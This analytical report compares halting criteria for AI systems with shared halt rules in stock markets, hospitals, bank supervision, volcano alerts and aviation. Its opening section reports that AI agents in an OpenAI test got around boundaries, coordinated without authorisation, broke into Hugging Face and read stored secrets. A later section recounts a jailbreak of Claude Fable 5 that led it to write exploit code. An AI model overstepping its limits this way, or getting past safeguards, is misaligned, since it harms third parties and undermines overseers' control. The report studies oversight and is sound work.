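The first is a set of escalation triggers based on severity. OpenAI's examples include trying to get around a boundary, coordinating with other agents without authorisation and bypassing another company's security. Each level of severity will have a required response. These triggers concern conduct, and agents did all three of these things before or during the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI hadn't yet defined the levels, so it isn't clear which behaviour would lead to a halt and which only to a warning.

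OpenAI also plans to specify who can pause or end an activity, isolate a system, notify affected parties and approve a restart. Restart approval might have mattered most on 7 July, but it would help only if the approver also had to find out what other teams had seen.

The third is automatic termination. OpenAI was building a system that alerts staff and ends the test if they don't respond within a short time. It eventually wants shutdown to be fully automatic for severe problems. It was also developing a way to stop every test of a given type across the company, which could have helped in July, when OpenAI didn't find the last running version of the research model until the 29th.

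Until automatic termination is ready, OpenAI relies on its 30-minute rule, under which staff should pause an activity unless they can establish that an alert is false. On 27 June, staff had traced the alert to real activity by agents, so they could hardly have established that it was false. If the rule had applied to the 19 July alert, it would have led to a pause by 12:33, more than two hours before the agents began reading OpenAI's stored secrets.

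However, the rule applies only to the most severe alerts, and OpenAI decides which those are. Staff who thought on 27 June that the agents' behaviour was a normal part of a hacking test might also have rated the alert low. Automatic termination wouldn't have helped that day either, because the staff did respond to the alert and then let the test continue.

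## The suspension of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026

A month before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which the company considered safe to offer. The two share an underlying model that is exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June with safeguards that blocked most cybersecurity requests. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, so only a small group of trusted partners could use it.

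Commerce Department agencies had tested Fable 5 and approved its launch only days before the release, according to people quoted in The Irish Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models*.

### From Amazon's warning to the shutdown

Amazon hosts Anthropic's models and has invested at least $13 billion in the company. Soon after the release, Amazon's researchers found a jailbreak, a way of prompting Fable 5 to bypass its safeguards. Anthropic later explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that the model then identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them.

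Amazon told Anthropic about the problem before telling the government. On 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised it with White House officials during a call about something else, and they encouraged him to tell the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Jassy told Bessent that day but stressed that the hacking abilities of every leading developer's models worried him. At least five other companies contacted officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

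Officials spent hours on Friday 12 June trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily. A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. and, without explaining the threat, gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down. Anthropic kept them running. At 5:21 p.m. it received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, and by about 10 p.m. both models were offline.

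Lutnick's letter required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to either model. It threatened criminal and civil penalties but gave no reason for the restrictions, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it disabled the models for everyone. In Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026), a US official says that when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, realised the letter would take the models offline, Lutnick replied that this was the goal.

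Amazon doesn't seem to have suspended anything itself. The detailed accounts by Fortune and Axios describe its warnings but no suspension, and Anthropic has said it disabled the models for all its customers to comply with the order.

### The criteria the three parties applied

None of the three cited a published threshold for withdrawing a model over a jailbreak to justify its position, so outsiders have to infer their criteria from what they said and did.

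Anthropic argued that the marginal risk was small. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), it called the vulnerabilities minor and previously known, and said other public models could find them without a jailbreak. It later reported that every model it had tested, including its own much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could also reproduce the one demonstrated exploit.

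The company never specified what would have justified a withdrawal. But it distinguished narrow jailbreaks from "universal" ones, which unlock a wide range of harmful abilities, and pointed out that no tester had found a universal one for Fable 5. It also hadn't seen a narrow jailbreak lead to harm. Its threshold was presumably near either a universal jailbreak or a narrow one that led to harm.

The government's criterion is harder to reconstruct. An administration official told Axios that other models weren't national security threats because they didn't surpass "the bar that Mythos set", and that anything at or above that level would have to go through the administration. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, described the jailbreak as enabling the "operability of a cyber weapon", as Rozenshtein reports. Together, these statements suggest a rule roughly like this: *A model as capable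 as Mythos may not stay on public release if someone has found a way past its safeguards.*

Anthropic was therefore assessing what the jailbreak had produced, while the government was apparently worried about what a jailbreak might produce from such a capable model. Both concerns are reasonable. If the output is available elsewhere, the developer can fairly say so, but it should still find out whether the same jailbreak can produce something more dangerous.

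Anthropic deliberately sets its filters to block many requests that are probably harmless, and it concluded that the jailbreak had reached only this safety margin. Katie Moussouris, a security expert who reviewed Amazon's report after Anthropic shared it with her, told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the findings. More than 80 cybersecurity executives signed an open letter calling the threat overstated, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). On the public evidence, Anthropic has the better argument about this jailbreak. The government says it ran its own tests but hasn't published them.

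Amazon's actions fit a criterion for reporting a problem better than one for halting a system. It told the developer, then the government, and left them to decide whether to halt. It hasn't explained what made this jailbreak serious enough to raise with officials, and Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026) notes that it is unclear whether the White House had asked for the tests. Amazon's suspension clause for cloud customers would have been an awkward basis for a halt, because it mainly covers customers' conduct, whereas Amazon had found a weakness in a product it was selling.

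### Why the government used export control law

Officials had few other legal tools. On 2 June President Trump had signed an executive order on AI security, but it set up a voluntary process for testing models before release and gave the government no means of stopping a model.

Export control law offered a quick alternative, the "is informed" letter, in which the Commerce Department privately tells one company that it now needs a licence to export something. The requirement applies at once, without public consultation. The department had regularly used such letters to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, but according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026), it had never issued one this broad. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control bureau, told Congress in July that other agencies hadn't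 reviewed the order and didn't need to (S&P Global, 2026).

Lutnick cited two legal grounds, which Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) examines. The first, a section of a 2018 statute, permits interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second, a regulation, covers exports that carry an "unacceptable risk" of diversion to military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia.

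The main legal dispute is whether using a model over the internet counts as an export, since users receive answers but not the model's weights. In 2009, 2011 and 2014 the department issued opinions that remote access to cloud software, without a transfer of the underlying technology, is not an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests its members thought the department didn't already have that power.

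The government's best reply may be that access alone can give away some of the technology through distillation, in which a rival sends a model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this unconvincing, because the export rules already deal with a similar case. Showing a program's source code to a foreigner in the United States can count as an export, but handing over the machine-readable version doesn't, even though an engineer can laboriously work backwards from it to the source.

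Rozenshtein also suggests that some of a model's answers could be controlled technology if they contain information needed to develop or use a cyberweapon. This argument is closer to what the government feared. But the order covered the models as a whole, so it also blocked harmless uses, such as a Canadian getting help with a spreadsheet.

The order's scope is a separate problem because the regulation on military intelligence applies to a list of countries, but Lutnick applied the licence requirement to foreigners of every nationality.

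Export control law also restricts access by nationality, which has little to do with whether a jailbreak is dangerous. Anthropic had to cut off allied governments that wanted the models for defence, as well as its own foreign engineers, some of whom might have helped to fix the flaw. In principle, it could still have served an American criminal who wanted to attack a bank. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, told the Financial Times that export control was "very poorly suited" to the government's aim.

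Rozenshtein thinks the legal basis is at least plausible on its face, but Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Fortune that it was on "very shaky legal ground". No court has ruled on the question. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June but dropped the case after access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). Spencer Fane, which criticizes the order, was Legion's law firm and is therefore an interested party.

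### The terms on which access returned

Mythos 5 returned before Fable 5, despite its weaker safeguards, because the government could choose who used it. On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to restore it for a list of approved organisations and for its own foreign staff. He reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

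On 30 June, 18 days after the order, he lifted the controls on both models. Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's platforms on 1 July and to Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds soon afterwards. Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99 percent of cases but also blocked harmless coding requests more often.

It isn't clear what standard the models had to meet. A US official told Axios that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, and the National Security Agency had rejected Anthropic's first changes as inadequate. Yet Anthropic says that CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If that is true of the old safeguards, it is hard to see what standard they failed to meet.

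According to Spencer Fane, Lutnick's letter of 30 June recorded three commitments by Anthropic: to look for and deal with security risks, to work with the government on standards for releasing models, and to report malicious activity. The department may reimpose the controls if Anthropic breaks these commitments or if "circumstances change". The letter didn't define those circumstances or provide for a hearing or an appeal, and its terms applied only to Anthropic.

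The settlement produced no general criterion for halting an AI system. Anthropic acknowledged that governments had "no agreed-upon standard for when to act" on a jailbreak, and began drafting a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The draft scores a jailbreak on how much it lets an attacker do beyond what existing tools allow, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort it needs and how easily others could find it.

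This scale rates the severity of jailbreaks but does not specify when to withdraw a model. For the most severe class, Anthropic promises to start mitigations immediately, which need not include a halt. The scale also largely reflects Anthropic's position in the June dispute. According to IT Brief New Zealand, a jailbreak counts as severe only if it goes beyond what is already widely available or substantially reduces the skill, time or resources an attacker needs. By that standard, Amazon's jailbreak would probably have scored low.

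Meanwhile, the executive order of 2 June directed the NSA to develop a classified test for identifying "covered frontier models". Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) points out that developers may not know in advance whether their models meet it. Mayer Brown suggests that the department could instead issue a formal export control that lists the technical parameters of concern, which would at least give every developer the same threshold.

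### Speed and discretion against a stated standard

The government has a good argument for acting before it has written a rule. Rulemaking takes months, while a working jailbreak can spread online within hours. Publishing a detailed threshold might also help attackers by revealing which abilities officials fear most and which weaknesses they have noticed.

Officials also had reasons to doubt Anthropic's judgment. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the company had added about 50 organisations to the 111 that the administration had approved to use Mythos. One was a South Korean telecoms firm that officials suspected of having ties to China. The NSA was already pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the order would never have happened if Anthropic had taken the jailbreak seriously and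 moved to fix it or pause access.

The need to act quickly justifies a short halt more easily than a long one. Suppose suspending the models costs customers $20 million a day and would prevent any coming attack, saving $5 billion. A three-day halt to investigate costs $60 million, so it is worthwhile if the chance of an attack is above 1.2 percent. An 18-day halt costs $360 million, so it is worthwhile only if the chance is above 7.2 percent. By the second week, officials had also had time to write down what Anthropic needed to fix.

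Critics object that nobody can check whether the government is applying an unstated criterion consistently. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 stayed on sale, even though Anthropic had found that the model could do everything described in Amazon's report. The administration was also in a bitter dispute with Anthropic over military use of its models, and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, publicly linked the order to that dispute. Dean Ball, a former Trump administration adviser quoted in Kahn (2026), *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, couldn't tell whether the motive was a wish to punish Anthropic or "extreme national-security hawkery".

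The administration maintained that the order was unrelated to those disputes, and some evidence supports this. Later in June it asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of approved customers, as Axios reported in *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026). That request fits a general concern about models at the level of Mythos. But Anthropic received an order after release rather than a request beforehand, and without a written standard, outsiders can't tell whether the difference in treatment was fair.

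On 18 June, four members of Congress, two from each party, asked Lutnick for the "standards, criteria, and evidentiary thresholds" behind the decision. They also asked who could restore access and whether the department had tested every developer's models against the same standard (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). A published halting criterion would have settled most of these questions in advance.

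An unstated criterion can also affect companies that never receive an order. Kessler told Congress that developers now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the voluntary process. Developers that can't tell what would trigger those tools have a strong incentive to agree to whatever officials ask. One person told Axios that the result was a "de-facto licensing regime".

Days before the order, Anthropic's Dario Amodei had proposed that the government should be able to block a model's release if an outside assessment found unacceptable risks in one of four areas, including cybersecurity. Forecast International's *Echoes of Export Control Past* (2026) observes that the June order came fairly close to this, since the concern was cybersecurity and the assessment came from Amazon. But Amazon sells competing models, so it is hardly a neutral assessor, and Amodei had also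 asked for protection against favouritism and arbitrary decisions. Whether to have a permanent licensing system was still in dispute in August, when David Sacks accused Amodei of wanting a "DMV for AI", a reference to the offices that license American drivers (Kahn, *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'*, 2026).

### Why the mismatch didn't prevent a halt

Fable 5 went offline about a day after Jassy spoke to Bessent, so differing criteria don't always lead to inaction. Of the three parties, the government had the lowest threshold for halting the system, and it found a way to act without the agreement of the other two. Differing criteria are more likely to leave a system running when the party with the lowest threshold doesn't know about the problem or has no power to act on it.

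Neither company clearly deferred to anyone in June. Anthropic had looked at the evidence and disagreed about what it meant. Amazon came closer to deferring, because it saw a weakness in a model it was hosting and left the decision to others. But Amazon may not have thought a halt was necessary. It also reported the weakness to a party that was able and willing to act, rather than assuming somebody else had noticed it, and its warning brought the halt forward.

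If Anthropic was right about the jailbreak, the June halt was needless, which is the kind of error the unilateralist's curse predicts. A shared criterion might have prevented it, but only if the parties had chosen marginal risk. If they had agreed on the government's apparent criterion, Anthropic would have had to withdraw Fable 5 as soon as Amazon reported the jailbreak.

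## What shared criteria achieved in markets, hospitals, banking, volcano warning and aviation

American stock exchanges, British hospitals, US bank supervisors and US volcano observatories have each replaced various local criteria or judgments with a common criterion. Aviation regulators already had similar rules in 2019, but they grounded the same aircraft on different days. Nobody has run a clean experiment comparing one shared criterion with several separate ones. The hospital studies come closest, and their results are mixed.

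### Price limits on American stock markets

In the United States, the same shares trade on many exchanges and other venues at once. During the flash crash of 6 May 2010, the market fell more than 5 percent within minutes and then recovered. About 14 percent of securities fell much further than the rest, and some traded at one cent.

The New York Stock Exchange had its own criterion for slowing down. When a share's price moved too sharply, the exchange paused fast electronic trading in it so that more buyers could arrive, while other venues kept trading. Some people thought this made the crash worse, because sell orders went to venues with few buyers instead of waiting in New York. Others thought the pause had attracted buyers who absorbed some of the selling. The CFTC and SEC's *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by the staff of the two US market regulators,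 gives both views without choosing between them. The harm from mismatched criteria was therefore still a hypothesis when the exchanges began to remove the mismatch.

The same report describes a pause that covered a whole market. At 2:45:28 p.m., the Chicago exchange CME automatically stopped trading for five seconds in a popular futures contract on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. Its software had detected that the next trades would set off a cascade of automatic sell orders. The price rebounded after the pause. It might have rebounded anyway, but sellers couldn't trade the same contract on another exchange during the pause.

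In June 2010 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) approved a trial of uniform trading pauses for individual shares, and on 31 May 2012 it approved a more elaborate system called "limit up-limit down", as the SEC's *New Measures to Address Market Volatility* explains. No venue may trade a share more than a set percentage above or below its reference price, which is normally its average price over the previous five minutes. For most large companies the limit is 5 percent, or 10 percent around the opening of the market. If the best available price stays at the limit for 15 seconds, the exchange that lists the share declares a five-minute pause, and every other venue must stop trading it too.

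#### The halts of 24 August 2015

The new system had its first severe test on the morning of 24 August 2015, when worries about China's economy sent American shares sharply lower at the opening. The Trade's *Market opening failures increased summer volatility* reported 1,278 halts in 327 exchange-traded products. Most such products are exchange-traded funds (ETFs), which hold a basket of investments and trade like shares. Markets Media's *August volatility draws SEC scrutiny on ETFs* gives an estimate of more than 1,000 ETF halts, about 85 percent of the day's total. The two reports are consistent if the 1,278 also includes halts in ordinary shares.

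Some of these halts reflected real trouble in the market. Gerig and Murphy, in *The Determinants of ETF Trading Pauses on August 24th, 2015*, found that trading volume had jumped while traders willing to take the other side had pulled back. ETFs that normally moved closely with the S&P 500 were especially likely to halt.

But a flaw in the criterion also contributed. If nobody traded a security in the opening auction, the system's first reference price was the midpoint between the highest offer to buy and the lowest offer to sell. Exchanges later told the SEC that this price was often skewed, and that most halts were in securities without an opening trade.

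Suppose an ETF closed at $50 on Friday and is worth $48 on Monday morning. Nervous traders offer to buy at $36 and sell at $50, so the midpoint is $43. If trades must stay within 10 percent of that midpoint, nobody can pay more than $47.30, which is less than the ETF is worth. The system then halts a fund whose value has fallen by only 4 percent. Since July 2016, the reference price in such cases has been the previous day's close. In this example, that would allow trades between $45 and $55, so the fund could trade normally.

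The halts may also have helped push some ETFs' prices away from the value of their holdings. Professional traders usually keep the two in line by buying whichever is cheaper and selling the other, but they can't do this safely if the fund or some of the shares it holds have stopped trading. Some funds did trade far below the value of their holdings that morning, though the halts were probably only part of the reason.

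The exchanges shared a criterion for halting trading, but they hadn't agreed on how to restart it. According to Compliance Week's *Exchanges join forces to harmonize trading halts* (2016), inconsistencies in when and how they responded made the day's problems worse. A year later they were working on common procedures. Under a later amendment, other venues have to wait for the listing exchange to reopen a share before they resume trading in it.

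Price limits fixed the problem of 2010, because one venue can no longer trade a share at a cent while another waits for buyers. It is harder to tell whether they make crashes less harmful overall, since nobody knows how August 2015 would have gone without them.

The comparison with other fields has limits. All trading venues see the same price for a share. A pause lasts five minutes, so a mistaken one does fairly little harm. The exchanges could also use more than a thousand halts from a single morning to find the flaw, whereas finding a similar flaw would take much longer in a field with one serious halt a year.

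### The MERIT trial of hospital emergency teams

Patients whose hearts stop on an ordinary hospital ward have often shown warning signs for hours beforehand. In the 1990s some Australian hospitals set up medical emergency teams, which staff could call before a patient collapsed. The hospitals also gave staff fixed criteria for calling, so that a nurse wouldn't have to decide alone whether a patient was sick enough to justify disturbing a specialist.

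*Introduction of the medical emergency team (MET) system* (MERIT study investigators, 2005) tested this approach in 23 Australian hospitals. Twelve, chosen at random, introduced a medical emergency team, while the other 11 kept their cardiac arrest teams and received no new calling criteria. Staff in the first group could call the team for a patient who, for example, took fewer than 5 or more than 36 breaths a minute, or had a pulse below 40 or above 140. They could also call if they were seriously worried about a patient, so the criteria combined several rules with one broad standard.

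The hospitals spent four months training staff and putting up posters, and attached the criteria to identity badges. The investigators then counted cardiac arrests, unexpected deaths and unplanned admissions to intensive care over six months.

Staff in the hospitals with the new teams made 8.7 emergency calls per 1,000 admissions, compared with 3.1 in the others. Yet the combined rate of bad outcomes was 5.31 per 1,000 in the hospitals with the new teams and 5.86 in the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. None of the three outcomes differed clearly on its own either.

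#### Calls that staff didn't make

Although the criteria were clear and printed on a badge, staff called the team for only 30 percent of the patients who met them and later went to intensive care.

That figure may overstate how many patients were missed, because staff may have found help in another way. *Evaluating processes of care and outcomes of children in hospital (EPOCH)*, the protocol for a later trial, says that about 90 percent of the patients who met MERIT's criteria were referred to intensive care teams, whether or not their hospital had an emergency team. If so, many patients without an emergency call still got help, and the criteria added little to what staff were already doing.

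According to the same protocol, fewer than half of the patients urgently admitted to intensive care had met the criteria. Combined with the 30 percent figure, this means that the criteria led to a call for less than 15 percent of those patients. Even if staff had called for every patient who met the criteria, they would have missed more than half of those admitted.

Later research found similar gaps at an earlier stage of a patient's decline. *Performance of the Afferent Limb of Rapid Response Systems*, a review of how hospitals detect deterioration and call for help, describes a study of 200 patients by Sprogis and colleagues. In the 24 hours before an emergency call, 157 had met a milder criterion that should have led to an urgent review. For 91 of those 157, nurses recorded no action the first time the patient met it. Some nurses may have acted without writing it down, but that is unlikely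 to explain all 91 cases.

#### Why MERIT found no clear benefit

One explanation is that the trial was too small. Chrysochoou and Gunn (2006), in *Demonstrating the benefit of medical emergency teams (MET) proves more difficult*, note that the investigators had expected 18 hospitals to be enough to detect a 30 percent reduction in bad outcomes. But those outcomes were rarer than expected, and hospitals differed from one another more than expected. Based on the trial's figures, detecting that reduction would have taken more than 100 hospitals.

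Outcomes for the two groups combined also improved between the start and end of the study. Hospitals without new teams may have picked up the idea from medical journals, or their cardiac arrest teams may already have been doing some of the same work. Either would have made the new teams look less useful than they were.

In *Baseline hospital performance and the impact of medical emergency teams*, Chen, Flabouris and colleagues (2009) reanalysed the data to see whether the teams helped most where outcomes had been worst. Among hospitals with new teams, for every 10 additional bad outcomes per 1,000 admissions at the start, the rate fell by about 6 more per 1,000. One hospital dropped from 15.4 to 5.9, while the worst hospital without a new team stayed at about 14 or 15.

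This evidence is suggestive but not very strong. The starting rates came from only two months of data, and a hospital will usually improve after an unlucky two months whatever it does. For cardiac arrests, hospitals without new teams showed the same pattern. When Chen and colleagues split the hospitals into those with high and low starting rates, the teams made no clear difference to the combined rate of bad outcomes in either half.

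Poor implementation is also a plausible explanation for MERIT's result. *Effect of the medical emergency team on long-term mortality following major surgery* studied one hospital that prepared for 12 months, compared with 4 in MERIT. It reports lower long-term mortality and 48.7 team calls per 1,000 surgical patients, more than five times MERIT's rate. But surgical patients differ from the general mix in MERIT, and a single hospital can improve for many reasons.

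MERIT shows that writing a criterion down, training people for a few months and tripling the number of calls can leave outcomes about the same, but it doesn't prove that fixed criteria are useless. It tested the criteria and the teams together, so it can't separate the value of one from the other.

### Britain's single early warning score

By 2012, British hospitals were using many different scores to recognise patients who were getting worse, and a nurse who changed hospitals might have to learn a new one. The Royal College of Physicians analysed hundreds of existing measures before recommending a single score for the whole National Health Service, according to the Commonwealth Fund's *UK physicians develop national scoring acutely ill patients*. The chair of the group that designed the score said it could save 6,000 lives, according to the College's *New National Early Warning Score could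 save 6,000 lives*.

The National Early Warning Score, or NEWS, gives points for abnormal breathing, oxygen level, blood pressure, pulse, temperature and consciousness, and for needing extra oxygen. The total runs from 0 to 20. For example, a patient breathing 22 times a minute gets 2 points, a pulse of 112 adds 2 and a temperature of 38.5°C adds 1. The total of 5 is the usual threshold for an urgent review by a doctor. None of the three readings would have met MERIT's criteria, so NEWS can identify patients who have several slightly abnormal readings.

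#### Fewer cardiac arrests, but no clear effect on survival

The largest study of the change, *Type of Track and Trigger system and incidence of in-hospital cardiac arrest* (Hogan, Hutchings and colleagues, 2020), used records of 13 million admissions to 106 English hospitals between 2009 and 2015. All the hospitals already had some kind of warning score, and 52 switched to NEWS while contributing data. The study therefore offers a rare comparison of a shared score with a variety of local ones.

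Using NEWS was associated with 9.4 percent fewer cardiac arrests on wards (plausible range about 5 to 14 percent), after the researchers adjusted for differences between patients and a general downward trend. Patients were no more likely to survive, either overall or after an arrest.

It is hard to know how much of the reduction came from sharing. NEWS had performed at least as well as the older scores in tests, and often better, so a hospital might have gained by adopting it even if no other hospital had. Some of the reduction may come from how hospitals count arrests. If doctors review a dying patient and decide that resuscitation would not help, nobody calls the resuscitation team, and the death is not counted as an arrest. Hogan and colleagues consider this one likely explanation, and a benefit in itself, because it spares patients a futile procedure.

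Scott, Jackson and colleagues (2026), in *Does the use of National Early Warning Scores (NEWS or NEWS2)*, reviewed 20 studies of the score and its updated version, NEWS2. In the 11 studies they pooled, the odds of dying in hospital were 21 percent lower with the score. But the improvement came from studies that compared a hospital before and after it adopted the score. The one randomised trial, in Belgium, found no difference in mortality. When Scott and colleagues removed results published only as conference abstracts, the reduction shrank to 9 percent and was no longer distinguishable from zero.

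They found no sign that the score harmed patients, but other researchers are less sure. *Unplanned transfers from wards to intensive care units*, a study of how well NEWS identifies patients who need urgent help, quotes a 2019 review suggesting that warning scores might even do harm because they might not perform as expected. Staff could trust a low score when they should be worried. The forecast of 6,000 lives saved remains unproven.

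#### What staff did when the score reached 5

A study at a Nottingham hospital trust helps explain why a score that predicts deterioration fairly well might not save many lives. *Real-world implementation of the National Early Warning Score-2* (Gonem, Lemberger and colleagues, 2024) examined nearly 36,000 sets of readings from respiratory patients, taken on evenings, nights and weekends in 2019. About 9,000 sets scored 5 or more. Only 586 of these, or 6.5 percent, led to an urgent medical review.

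This is less alarming than it sounds because the same patient could produce a high score every hour, and many patients already had a treatment plan. Patients with lung disease may score high even when stable. The hospital let experienced nurses filter the alerts, partly because sending a doctor to every one would have overwhelmed the night staff.

The nurses seem to have chosen fairly well which patients to have reviewed. They were more likely to request a review when a patient needed more oxygen than before or had one extremely abnormal reading. More than half of the reviews led to a change in treatment. The nurses also requested 101 reviews for patients who scored below 5, and these were more likely to change treatment than reviews of patients who scored exactly 5. The single threshold was therefore a poor substitute for a nurse's judgment near the borderline.

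But filtering also allows mistakes. Scott and colleagues cite research in which staff often didn't follow the procedure for seeking help, partly because of fear, hierarchy and low confidence. The score had removed most of the ambiguity about whether a patient met the criterion, which laboratory experiments suggest should have made people more likely to act, but staff still had to be willing to wake a senior doctor.

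Hospitals can also measure a patient's pulse whenever they like, and they can test a threshold against millions of past patients. A shared criterion for rarer or less measurable events would have neither advantage. A false alarm in a hospital also usually takes little time to check, perhaps half an hour of a doctor's day.

### Capital triggers for American banks

In the 1980s, American supervisors allowed hundreds of insolvent savings and loan associations, which mainly made mortgage loans, to stay open in the hope that they would recover, but many lost more money. Supervisors had wide discretion over when to act, and closing a lender meant admitting that it had failed under their supervision. The clean-up cost taxpayers about $124 billion.

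Congress tried to end these delays in 1991 with "prompt corrective action", under which a bank's capital determines what its supervisor must do. Capital is roughly the value of what the bank owns minus what it owes. During the financial crisis of 2007 to 2010, a bank needed capital of at least 10 percent of its assets, weighted by risk, to count as "well capitalized". Below 8 percent, it faced limits on growth and had to submit a plan to rebuild its capital. If its tangible equity, a stricter measure of capital, fell to 2 percent of total assets, its supervisor generally had to close it or put it under outside control within 90 days.

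The system worked as intended in good times. The economists Raj Aggarwal and Kevin Jacques found in 2001 that banks raised their capital ratios after the law took effect, including banks that already met the minimum. The American economy was also recovering in those years and new international capital rules had arrived, so the triggers probably explain only part of the increase.

The capital thresholds that trigger prompt corrective action did much less in the financial crisis. A 2011 review by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, found that every bank that went through the process because of low capital and then failed had caused a loss to the deposit insurance fund. As a share of the banks' assets, these losses were similar to those from failed banks that had never gone through it. Supervisors told the auditors that the process still helped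 them close banks in an orderly way and pushed some owners to put in more money.

The main weakness was that capital is slow to reflect a bank's problems. A bank with $1 billion in assets and $50 million in capital has a capital ratio of 5 percent. If $40 million of its loans will never be repaid, its true capital is $10 million, or about 1 percent of assets. But the published ratio stays at 5 percent until the bank admits the losses, which it has strong reason to delay. The auditors found that supervisors had often noticed problems well before capital fell, and recommended considering additional triggers based on other signs of trouble.

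Washington Mutual, the largest American bank ever to fail, was still officially well capitalized when its supervisor closed it in September 2008. Customers had withdrawn $16.7 billion in ten days, and the bank ran out of cash before its reported capital fell to the trigger level.

Officials also regained discretion through the way the criterion was measured. In May 2008 the mortgage lender IndyMac was about to lose its well-capitalized status. The shared numerical criterion fixed what a senior official at its supervisor had to do, so he allowed a change in the number. The Treasury's inspector general later found that he had let IndyMac count $18 million received in May as if it had arrived by the end of March. IndyMac kept its status on paper, failed in July and cost the insurance fund more than $10 billion.

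Prompt corrective action is the closest of these cases to a legal duty to halt, because the supervisor must act once a bank reaches a threshold. But bank supervisors already had decades of standard accounts, and auditors can count the loss from a failed bank in dollars, so supervisors could discover within a few years that the triggers came too late.

### One alert scale for American volcanoes

Until 2006, the observatories that monitor America's volcanoes had their own alert systems and practices. Alaska's, for example, used colours and was designed largely for aircraft, since ash can stop a jet's engines. An airline or emergency manager dealing with several observatories could receive different warnings for similar activity.

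In 2006 the US Geological Survey gave all its volcano observatories the same two alert scales. The levels for hazards on the ground are *normal*, *advisory*, *watch* and *warning*, and those for aviation are green, yellow, orange and red. The levels have written descriptions but no numerical thresholds. *Watch* can mean either that a volcano is showing increasing unrest or that it is already erupting but poses limited danger.

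Carina Fearnley and three colleagues studied the move to a single alert system at five observatories, in Alaska, the Cascades, Hawaii, Long Valley and Yellowstone, and published *Standardisation of the USGS Volcano Alert Level System* in 2012. They concluded that social, political and economic pressures had driven the move more than any scientific need. They also found that the single system clashed with local practice, because volcanoes behave differently, the people near them need different information, and each observatory has its own relationships with the officials who use its warnings.

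In a second study, published in 2013, Fearnley found that scientists chose an alert level by considering both their instrument readings and how the change would affect the people who received it. They had reason to consider those effects, because when the Geological Survey issued a notice in 1982 about possible volcanic activity near the California resort of Mammoth Lakes, property prices fell and many residents were furious, and no eruption followed.

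The observatories now use the same alert terms, but each still decides locally when to apply each one. A fixed numerical threshold would have reduced this discretion, but it is hard to see what number would work. Yellowstone has roughly 1,500 to 2,500 earthquakes in an ordinary year, and the same number at a usually quiet volcano would be a serious sign of unrest.

That may be sensible, because a pilot who crosses several regions benefits from knowing that orange means broadly the same thing everywhere, even if two groups of scientists might raise the alert to orange at slightly different times. But Fearnley's work relied on interviews and observation, and didn't measure whether warnings became earlier or more accurate. The alert scale is also closer to a reporting criterion than a halting one. Observatories issue the warnings, but civil authorities decide whether to evacuate a town and airlines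 decide whether to reroute a flight.

### The grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX

On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines Boeing 737 MAX crashed shortly after take-off, killing all 157 people on board. Less than five months earlier, another nearly new MAX had crashed off Indonesia soon after take-off, killing 189. Regulators around the world had much the same public information, but they didn't act together.

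| Date in March 2019 | Some of the regulators that stopped MAX flights |
|---|---|
| 11 | China, Indonesia |
| 12 | Singapore, Australia, the United Kingdom, the European Union |
| 13 | Canada, the United States |

China's regulator pointed to the similarity between the two crashes, both of new aircraft during take-off, and said it had zero tolerance for safety hazards. On 12 March the European Union's aviation agency acted because it couldn't rule out that the crashes had similar causes. The same day, the acting head of the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), Daniel Elwell, said its review showed "no systemic performance issues" and gave no basis for grounding the aircraft. He added that no other authority had given the FAA data that would justify doing so.

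The FAA was waiting for evidence that connected the crashes, and received it on 13 March. Refined satellite tracking showed that the Ethiopian aircraft had climbed and dived in a pattern similar to the Indonesian one, and wreckage gave information about the aircraft's configuration just after take-off. The FAA grounded the MAX that afternoon, while still describing a common cause as a possibility that needed investigation.

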